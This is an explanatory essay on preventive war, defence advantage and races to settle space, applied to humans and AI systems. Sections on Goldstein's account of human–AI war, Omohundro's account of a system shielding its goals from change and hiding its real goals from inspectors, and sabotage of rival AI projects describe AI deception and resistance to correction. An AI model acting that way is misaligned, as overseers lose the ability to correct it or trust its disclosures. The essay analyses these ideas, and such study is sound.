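Suppose the incumbent can attack the latecomer's home, which is worth 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If the incumbent has a 90% chance of winning now, it can expect 80 units from war. If its chance will soon fall to 50%, the most it can hope for from a later peaceful deal is 60 units, because the latecomer would rather fight than give up more. The incumbent therefore attacks now. In general, it attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses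 from fighting as a share of the prize, which here means by more than 20 percentage points. This assumes that the period before the latecomer catches up is short compared with the future that both care about.

Powell's condition is almost the same. In his model, war destroys a share d of the prize, and the declining side fights if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall has to be more than 25 percentage points. In Fearon's version, the rising side dictates the later deal, so the declining side gets no share of what war would have destroyed, and a smaller fall is enough to make it fight.

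A moderate defence advantage can increase the danger to a latecomer, even though the latecomer's own defences help to protect it. Suppose the two sides commit equal resources, but the incumbent's better technology makes each of its units worth nine of the latecomer's. If k is the defence advantage, Tullock's formula gives the incumbent's attack a 9/(9 + k) chance of success now and a 1/(1 + k) chance once the latecomer has caught up.

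| k | Incumbent's chance now | Incumbent's chance later | Fall | Does it attack now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 40 points | Yes |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 points | Yes |
| 10 | 47% | 9% | 38 points | Yes |
| 30 | 23% | 3% | 20 points | Borderline |
| 100 | 8% | 1% | 7 points | No |

The incumbent's motive to attack early is strongest at a k of 3, because it would probably win now and probably lose later. The motive disappears only when k is above about 30, where even a ninefold lead gives the incumbent little chance. At a k of 10, a latecomer can get the same odds as at a k of 30 by putting three times as many units on guard. It must do this before the incumbent decides to attack, so a latecomer that expects hostility should fortify its home before it does anything else that looks threatening.

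The technological ceiling limits the incumbent's fear as well. If k is high, an incumbent at the ceiling will still be safe at home after the latecomer catches up, so it has less to gain from a war now. The fear would return if the latecomer kept collecting matter and energy until it was much larger than the incumbent.

The latecomer could also grow more slowly, or give up some of what makes it strong. Fearon points out that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. When power shifts gradually, there is time for a series of small adjustments. Powell found that large, rapid shifts are the ones that lead to war, and self-improvement could produce shifts of that kind.

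Conceding territory can have the same effect if the territory is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared Stalin might use them to demand more. An incumbent might give up a moon full of ore but fight to keep a smaller one that commanded the approaches to its home.

Even in a stable peace, both sides must keep spending on defence. Suppose two rivals together spend 20% of their output each year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of it. In Powell's model, at least one of them would then prefer war if both cared enough about the distant future, because the winner could stop spending on defence. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the continuing cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Intelligences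 that expected to live for millions of years would give this burden great weight. A high k reduces the spending needed, so here a defence advantage does directly help to keep the peace.

### Applying the theory to AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein used Fearon's theory to examine conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He assumed that the systems' goals conflict with people's and that the systems can plan around what others will do. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

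Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. A score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and no war of this kind has been fought before. People know how a biological weapon affects a human army, but it may do nothing to a computer. Many human leaders might also refuse to believe that AI systems could fight them at all, and so be certain of winning.

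He also expects large shifts in power. AI systems have improved predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities have appeared suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. The two sides might argue over whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves, or whether people should be allowed to keep an off switch. Such disputes are hard to settle by compromise because each concession changes who would win the next dispute.

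Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would spread once it began. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without an explicit agreement. Each side follows an obvious rule, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas, because it expects the other to do the same. A war between humans and AI systems might be harder to limit this way, because the AIs might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of human ones, and their data centres might be inside human cities. These problems could make a war larger, but they don't explain why one would start.

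Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, more trade between people and AI systems, and AI citizenship in democratic states. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Some of these proposals face the same problems they are meant to solve. A limit on growth, for example, would require AI systems to give up future strength in return for promises that people might later break. Another proposal is to make AI systems so different that they find it hard to act together. That could make an attack less likely, but it would also leave nobody able to make an agreement on behalf of them all.

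His argument shows how war could happen even between rational sides, but it doesn't give a probability of war. It also depends on AI systems acting together on a large scale. He thinks they could do so without a formal government, for example by voting online and pooling money, or by fighting as loosely connected guerrillas.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

States might face a preventive-war problem with one another before any AI system did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it succeeds and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on model training to missile strikes on data centres. Each state would then give up its bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage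 it.

They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

An important weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before its rival achieves dominance. It must judge from incomplete evidence whether a project is a bid for dominance or ordinary commercial research. If the decisive advance is in software, outsiders may see little sign of it. A state could wait until it is too late to stop its rival, or act too early and start the war it wanted to avoid. Letting rivals inspect data centres would reduce these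 mistakes, but it would also show them where to strike.

The scheme also depends on attack being easier than defence, since Hendrycks and colleagues base it on the relative ease of sabotaging a large AI project. If one state learned to protect its data centres much better than the others, it could go ahead with its bid, and rivals that saw this coming would have a reason to strike first. A defence advantage would therefore make this form of deterrence less stable.

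### Attackers with other aims

Premise 4 assumes that an attacker wants resources and dislikes losing them. Some attackers care more about a creed than about gain, and others don't mind desperate odds. Fearon thought few leaders had been willing to risk their state's existence just for the sake of gambling, with Hitler as a possible exception.

If an attacker sees fighting as a duty, there may be no peaceful deal that both sides would accept. Suppose the latecomer has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100 units and values the war itself at another 15. It won't accept less than 75 units to stay at peace. The incumbent, which would lose 10 units by fighting, won't give up more than 70. Sharing honest information wouldn't help, because the two sides already agree about the odds and each knows what the other wants.

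Defence still works against an attacker that can't be deterred. Suppose a fanatical latecomer commits all its 100 units, whatever the odds, to taking a moon that the incumbent values at 100. At a k of 10, the incumbent does best by spending about 22 units, which gives it a 68% chance of keeping the moon. Its expected gain, after spending, is about 47 units, compared with 90 against a latecomer it could deter.

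Human fanatics sometimes lose their zeal or leave power, but a self-improving intelligence might never do either. In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro called a system's goals its most precious possession. He said the system would copy them and protect them from change, because a future version with different goals would usually do the wrong things by the system's present standards. An intelligence that wanted to eliminate all rivals would therefore protect that goal as carefully as a chess robot would protect its goal of winning games.

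An attack can also benefit those who order it while harming their own side. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction fights because victory would make the faction more likely to stay in power, even though a peaceful deal would leave the country better off. A civilisation spread over many star systems might have this problem if its parts competed for control, though a single intelligence with consistent goals wouldn't.

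### Proving strength and intentions

Rivals that want to avoid a pointless war can try to agree beforehand on who would win. In the same talk, Omohundro described how some gazelles show a cheetah that they are fast. A fit gazelle that sees a cheetah leaps about four feet into the air instead of running away at once. The leap uses energy and time that a slow gazelle would need to escape. The cheetah ignores the gazelles that leap and chases those that run. Both animals benefit, because a failed chase exhausts them both.

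Such a signal is believable because a weak sender would lose more by imitating it than a strong one would by sending it. An incumbent could send a similar signal by melting an empty asteroid with its lasers while the latecomer watched. That would prove the power of the lasers without revealing where the incumbent keeps them or how it plans to fight. But it wouldn't prove that the incumbent's software was free of flaws, and a latecomer that had found a flaw might still attack.

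Proof of strength doesn't prove peaceful intentions, since lasers that can defend a moon may also be able to attack one. Omohundro suggested that AI systems could show each other their source code, which people can't do with their minds. If the details could be worked out, a system might prove that it would keep a promise. That would help with the prisoner's dilemma, and it would also help avoid preventive war if a growing latecomer could prove that it would never attack.

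One weakness, which Omohundro himself pointed out, is that the best secret strategy would be to convince the other side that it had seen the real goals while keeping them somewhere else. An incumbent that inspected a latecomer's program would also need to know that every machine the latecomer owned was running it, and that the latecomer wouldn't rewrite it later. Showing the code might also help the incumbent find flaws to exploit.

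He proposed instead that the two sides use a separate agent that both could inspect, much as a buyer and a seller trust an escrow agent to hold money. The latecomer could give this agent sole control of its long-range weapons, with instructions to release them only if somebody attacked. The incumbent would then have to check one machine instead of a whole civilisation, though it would still have to watch for weapons the latecomer had built in secret.

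### Whether belief in easy conquest has caused wars

All these calculations depend on what each side believes its chances are, and those beliefs may be wrong. Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated attack. They expected an advantage from mobilising first and feared that a rival's growth would soon leave them exposed, so they took risks they might otherwise have avoided. In the trench warfare that followed, defence proved much stronger than they had expected. If Van Evera is right, a war can start even when k is well above 1, because leaders believe it is lower.

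In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Stephen Van Evera extended the argument to Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. He concluded that war is much more likely when conquest is easy or when leaders think it is. He thought that modern great powers had seldom been easy to conquer, but that their leaders had often believed they were.

Van Evera's critics object to both his measure of the offence-defence balance and his main example, the First World War. He counted geography, popular support for governments and diplomacy as part of the balance, along with weapons and tactics, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a war. Keir Lieber, who had already questioned whether technology explains war, argued in 2007 that German leaders expected a long and bloody struggle in 1914 and went to war anyway. If he is right, a mistaken belief in easy victory probably does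 not explain their decision.

Fearon takes a position between the two. He accepts that leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but notes that this became a concern only late in the crisis, and that they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the belief narrowed the range of possible deals and so made other problems more dangerous, such as Germany's fear of growing Russian power, which he doubts would have caused the war by itself. In general, he thinks preventive motives cause war more often than the fear of a first strike does.

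Statistical studies haven't settled the question. Karen Ruth Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?* (2003), found that great powers attacked and conquered one another more often in periods when offence had the advantage. But Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, in *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), found little support for the idea that such periods have more wars and armed disputes. Each study had to classify whole periods of history as favouring attack or defence, and scholars have often disagreed about such judgements.

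Fearon also gives a reason why easier attack might sometimes prevent war. Weapons that make total victory more likely also make total defeat more likely, so leaders who care most about survival may be less willing to fight.

Self-improving intelligences might estimate their chances better than the leaders of 1914 did, but they would have less experience to draw on. European officers had seen trenches and machine guns used in the Russo-Japanese War nine years earlier, and many still concluded that a determined attacker could win. Two mature intelligences that had never fought, or seen others fight, would have to rely entirely on their own models of how a war would go.

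## What rivals compete for when attack does not pay

Suppose two mature intelligences have studied each other's defences and correctly concluded that an attack would lose more than it gained. They still want more matter and energy. Almost everything within reach belongs to nobody, so each can get more of both by reaching an empty star system first.

### The race for empty star systems

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise space. A seed, a spacecraft that carries whatever a new colony needs, lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows there and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it.

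Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive to found new colonies. Some colonies could give up part of that tenfold growth for speed, by launching earlier with fewer seeds or by sending seeds faster at greater risk. Their descendants would reach the next oases first. Others could overtake them in the same way, until the colonies at the front had no growth left to give up. On average, only one seed from each of those colonies would then survive, so each colony would use up everything it launched just to replace itself further out.

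The colonists needn't want this. Hanson assumed only that their values vary, that each colony can act on its own, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to make up the whole front. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting, so the region behind it could look almost unused. Hanson thought such a wave might already have passed the Sun. He admitted that settlers with other preferences might follow and use what was left, though a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would have reached only about half the volume the first had.

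In this model, no holder loses an oasis to a later arrival. The waste occurs even though defence is perfect and nobody fights.

Longer journeys might avoid much of this waste. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's many generations of colonies with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and uses limited resources. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill writes that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If so, one round of launches could claim most of the reachable universe, and no colony would have to use up its resources to keep up with rivals.

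The speed of light also limits how much a racer can gain by using more energy. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 0.999c arrives about 2,500 years after a light signal sent at the same moment. Using more energy to go faster can save at most about 2,500 years, so a later probe cannot overtake a rival that left 3,000 years earlier at 0.999c.

Millidge's claim that whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it doesn't apply to a probe that has just landed. If material and heat limits allowed a one-tonne probe to double its machinery every year, the machinery would outweigh Ceres, the largest asteroid, after 60 years. That much machinery might secure one star system, but spreading across the rest of a galaxy like the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years. Two probes that landed on opposite sides of the galaxy a few thousand years apart would end up sharing it.

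*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three co-authors, models civilisations that appear at different times and places, spread at one common speed, and prevent new ones from arising where they have settled. The paper estimates that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. In the model, each place belongs to whoever arrives first, and there are no later wars over borders. This is reasonable for estimating when civilisations appear, since any occupier would prevent new ones from arising. But the model assumes stable borders, so it gives no evidence that real borders would hold.

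### How much a race uses up

Suppose n claimants race for a star system worth V units. Each claimant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and none gets its effort back. If each spends x units, a little more effort raises a claimant's expected prize by V(n − 1)/(n²x) per extra unit. Claimants stop adding effort when this return falls to one, at x = V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two claimants therefore use up half the value of the prize, while ten use up 90% and each expect a net gain of one unit from a system worth 100.

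The waste depends on how much extra effort improves a claimant's odds. If the fastest claimant were certain to win, the claimants would together use up the whole prize on average. Near light speed, it is more plausible that doubling the effort would improve a claimant's odds by only 15%, in which case ten claimants would together use up 18% of the prize.

A winner must also guard what it has won, and deterring every attack takes V/k units. Claimants who expect this will race only for what is left after guarding. The table shows what happens to 100 units when ten claimants race, with each one's chance of winning proportional to its effort, and when they agree on equal shares and each guards its own.

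| k | Used for guarding | Used in the race | Left after a race | Left after an agreed division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 89.1 | 9.9 | 99 |

Raising k from 2 to 100 saves 49 units of guarding, but the claimants use up 44 more units racing, because a prize that is easier to keep is more worth racing for. A defence advantage therefore does little to reduce total waste unless the claimants also avoid the race. If they agree on how to divide the prize, they save more than half of what they would otherwise use up, provided k is above about 2 for ten claimants or above 3 for two.

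### Dividing it beforehand

At noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people raced for two million acres in what is now Oklahoma. Some, later nicknamed sooners, had slipped in early and hidden near the best land. In 1901 the American government used a lottery to distribute land nearby, and more than 160,000 people registered for about 13,000 homesteads. The lottery left most people without land, as the race had, but a faster horse no longer improved anyone's chances.

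*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann, supports an equal division of space. It takes up Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal, tradable share of all unclaimed resources in space. This would happen only once, and people would have to provide for their descendants from their own shares. Peterson and Duettmann wrote the paper for the Foresight Institute with Miller, a computer scientist then at Google, and Google Research hosts it. The paper is undated, but its latest references are from 2017.

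The proposal would avoid the waste of a race, and it would give people capital to live on once machines did every job better than they could. Peterson and colleagues would put most of each share in trust and release it gradually, because nobody has experience of owning a star. They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share is. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but dividing a universe among billions of people with different tastes would be much harder.

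A division is hard to enforce while the shares are still empty. If one party lands early in another's share and fortifies it, a defence advantage protects the cheat. Hanson pointed out on a mailing list in March 1998 that property rights could only slow settlement down, and that the resources needed to catch settlers who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A division is therefore best enforced at home, where rivals can watch one another's launches and stop a probe before it leaves. Once the parties have occupied their shares, a large defence advantage protects the division without much policing.

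In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expected the result to depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Without large-scale coordination, natural selection would determine their behaviour, as it does among animals.

### Gaining ground from a well-defended holder

When every system within reach has an owner, a rival can still gain through trade, faster growth, purchase, persuasion or infiltration. None of these requires a battle, but not all of them are peaceful. Peterson and colleagues call an interaction voluntary when all its participants expect to benefit. To count as peaceful, it should also leave the owner free to refuse without losing anything it already had, and the owner should understand what it is agreeing to.

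Ordinary trade passes this test, but mature intelligences might have little to exchange. Each would already have every useful design, and bulk goods are hard to move between stars. Accelerating hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 0.5% of its mass-energy, while fusing it into helium releases only 0.7%. Launching the fuel would therefore use most of the energy it could supply, and slowing it down would take more. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the launch would take less than 1% of the fusion energy, but the trip to the nearest star would last more than 400 years. They might gain more by trading records, works of art and promises about how each will use its own territory.

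Growth also passes if it doesn't harm others. Solar collectors built close to a star, for instance, can harm others by shading collectors further out. Even harmless growth can eventually threaten the peace if it makes one side more than k times as strong as its neighbour.

Purchase raises the same problem. Each sale may benefit both sides, but a buyer that keeps buying could become strong enough to take what remains. It also matters who has the right to sell. In 1803 the United States bought Louisiana from France for $15 million, but neither government asked the Native American nations who lived on most of it.

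Persuasion can succeed where an army could not. In 1989 East Germany had strong border defences and several hundred thousand Soviet troops on its soil. In March 1990 its citizens voted mainly for parties that wanted rapid unification with West Germany, and by October the state no longer existed. A single intelligence that protects its goals would be harder to win over than a population, though argument could still change its beliefs about how to achieve those goals. Honest argument is peaceful, but a message designed to exploit a flaw in the listener's reasoning is closer to an attack, because a listener that understood how the message worked wouldn't accept it.

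Infiltration fails the test outright. If a latecomer plants a program that takes over an incumbent's guards, it gets the moon with its defences intact, perhaps without fighting. Infiltration has its own k, which may be far below the k for an assault. Attack can therefore still pay against an incumbent that faces this threat, however strong its defences against assault are.

Peterson and colleagues think voluntary exchange should also guide the development of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried that one superintelligence might suddenly take over, so they wanted to give it the right goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines and institutions. It has no single goal, but voluntary dealings tend to move it towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They would rather strengthen this process than replace it with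 a designed goal, which would require settling moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. Their model is the American constitution, which set rival powers against one another mainly to prevent tyranny rather than to create an ideal society.

A defence advantage would support an order based on voluntary exchange, because a party that can defend itself can refuse a bad deal. But voluntary exchange protects only those who have something to offer or the power to refuse. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have nothing to offer, which is why they want people to own capital. Their proposal does less for beings that own nothing, such as animals or minds made for their creator's use.

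### Whether agents that want more than growth lose out

In *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) asked whether agents that value things like joy, beauty and care for the weak would lose to agents that only want power. He separated this from a problem that people often confuse with it, which is that an arms race or a race to settle space may leave everybody worse off than they could have been. Since the competitors would all prefer to stop, they can agree to do so if they can make their promises credible. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races.

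Carlsmith's second problem remains even when rivals can make binding agreements. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can gain resources by copying whatever their rivals do, then use them differently. Carlsmith thinks this may well be false. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy them without giving up what it wanted. It couldn't negotiate a slower race either, because the locusts want to burn things anyway.

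A small advantage in speed matters more when rivals travel well below the speed of light. Suppose the rivals leave at half the speed of light, and locusts leave the same place 100 years later, travelling 1% faster. The locusts overtake them after about 5,000 light years and reach everything beyond that first. If the rivals travel at 0.999c instead, the locusts can't go much faster, and the same head start keeps the rivals ahead for nearly 100,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way.

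Locusts that arise inside a civilisation threaten its expansion more than equally fast ones that start far away. With a 1% advantage in speed, locusts that start elsewhere still leave the slower civilisation a sphere whose radius is about 50 times the distance between the two starting points.

When k is high, a slower side that has settled can defend its holdings and still have most of its resources free for whatever it values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to Hanson in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but a large defence advantage makes Dai's suggestion more plausible.

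Carlsmith isn't convinced that defence has the advantage in space, and he was surprised by how confident other people are that it does. If it doesn't, everyone else might have to match the locusts' arsenals. He also listed disadvantages that good agents might have even if there were no locusts. They may refuse to lie or exploit others, have frail humans to protect, or hold values that are harder to spread by persuasion. Strong borders could stop a ruthless rival from using some of these disadvantages to conquer good agents, but they wouldn't stop it from persuading people.

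He proposes preventing such agents from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. An authority with that much control could become a tyranny or stop all progress. He also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since building spaceships takes intelligence, and intelligence may come with consciousness. He still concludes that the best futures would need considerable control over this kind of competition. A high k makes early control important, because locusts that already hold a star system are as hard to dislodge as anyone else.

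### Whether the first allocation would last

If defence is strong enough for the first division of star systems to last, it matters how they are divided. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill considers three ways to divide them. If each system goes to whoever reaches it first, the groups most powerful when settlement begins get nearly everything. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. A planned division might be fairer, but its designers could be wrong about what is fair, and their mistake might last as long as the division does.

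MacAskill allows for later trade and gifts, but expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first. Peterson and colleagues seem to disagree when they cite the economist Ronald Coase. On their account of his theorem, clear ownership and costless bargaining lead to an efficient outcome whatever the initial distribution. But an efficient outcome can still be very unequal, because efficiency only means that no further deal could benefit one party without harming another. If one party starts with 90 systems and another with ten, trade may make both better off while leaving the first with most of what is valuable.

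Differences in patience could shift shares of resources more than ordinary trade does. Suppose two holders each start with 100 units of fuel. One saves all of it, while the other burns 1% of what it has left every thousand years. After 100,000 years the second has about 37 units, so the first holds 73% of what remains, although neither has taken anything from the other.

A state can also lose territory from within. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, but they couldn't stop it from breaking up into fifteen states. A defence advantage might even make such breakups more likely, because a star system that can hold off a foreign invader can also hold off the government that settled it. Lasting borders would then be those around the smallest units able to defend themselves, and a founder who claimed 1,000 systems could lose most of them without an outside attack.

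MacAskill describes ways a founder might prevent this. It could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. It could also create citizens who approved of the regime. Such a system might last a very long time, but only if it kept working in every settlement. The builders might have misunderstood the constitution they asked the AI to enforce, or left a flaw that every copy shared.

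MacAskill doesn't claim that all this is certain. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future might be by only about a third. He also warns that rulers who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more.

### Who benefits from secure holdings

When k is high, a small community can refuse to be absorbed by a much stronger neighbour. It can keep its own laws, beliefs and ways of living even if everyone around it thinks they are foolish. Many such communities could try different ideas about how to live, and the others would not have to repeat one community's mistakes.

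Strong defences also protect cruel governments. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, during which well over a million people died. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove them from power within weeks. Vietnam had its own reasons for invading, but the killing would probably have gone on longer if Cambodia had been easy to defend. A ruler who held a star system securely could also create new minds to mistreat, and those minds might have no way to escape.

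Easier conquest would help rescuers only when they were stronger than the people they wanted to stop, and it would help cruel conquerors just as much. MacAskill thinks that people who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. If he is right, making conquest easier is unlikely to make the world kinder.

Suppose any ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel. If 100 systems each have their own secure and independent ruler, about five of the rulers will probably be cruel, and nobody can remove them. If a single ruler governs all 100, there is a 5% chance that every system will be miserable. The expected number of cruelly governed systems is five in both cases. Someone who most fears a universal tyranny should prefer the independent rulers, but would have to accept that some people will almost certainly suffer where no one can reach them.

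Outsiders could still help peacefully by offering refuge, refusing to trade, or paying for people's release. Between the early 1960s and 1989, West Germany bought the freedom of more than 30,000 East German political prisoners. The payments rescued people whom no army could safely have reached, but they also made holding prisoners a source of income for the East German government.

Secure holdings would also preserve any injustice in how the holders got them. The Oklahoma land had belonged to Native American nations before the government opened it to settlers, so even the orderly lottery of 1901 was fair only to the people who entered it. Dividing space among the first parties able to travel there would leave out everyone who came later or was too weak to negotiate.

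As a precaution, the parties could grant star systems for a limited time and then review the division. But if k is high, a holder who refused to leave would be hard to evict. Leaving most systems empty while the parties took more time to decide would keep more choices open, provided that they could stop anyone from launching early.
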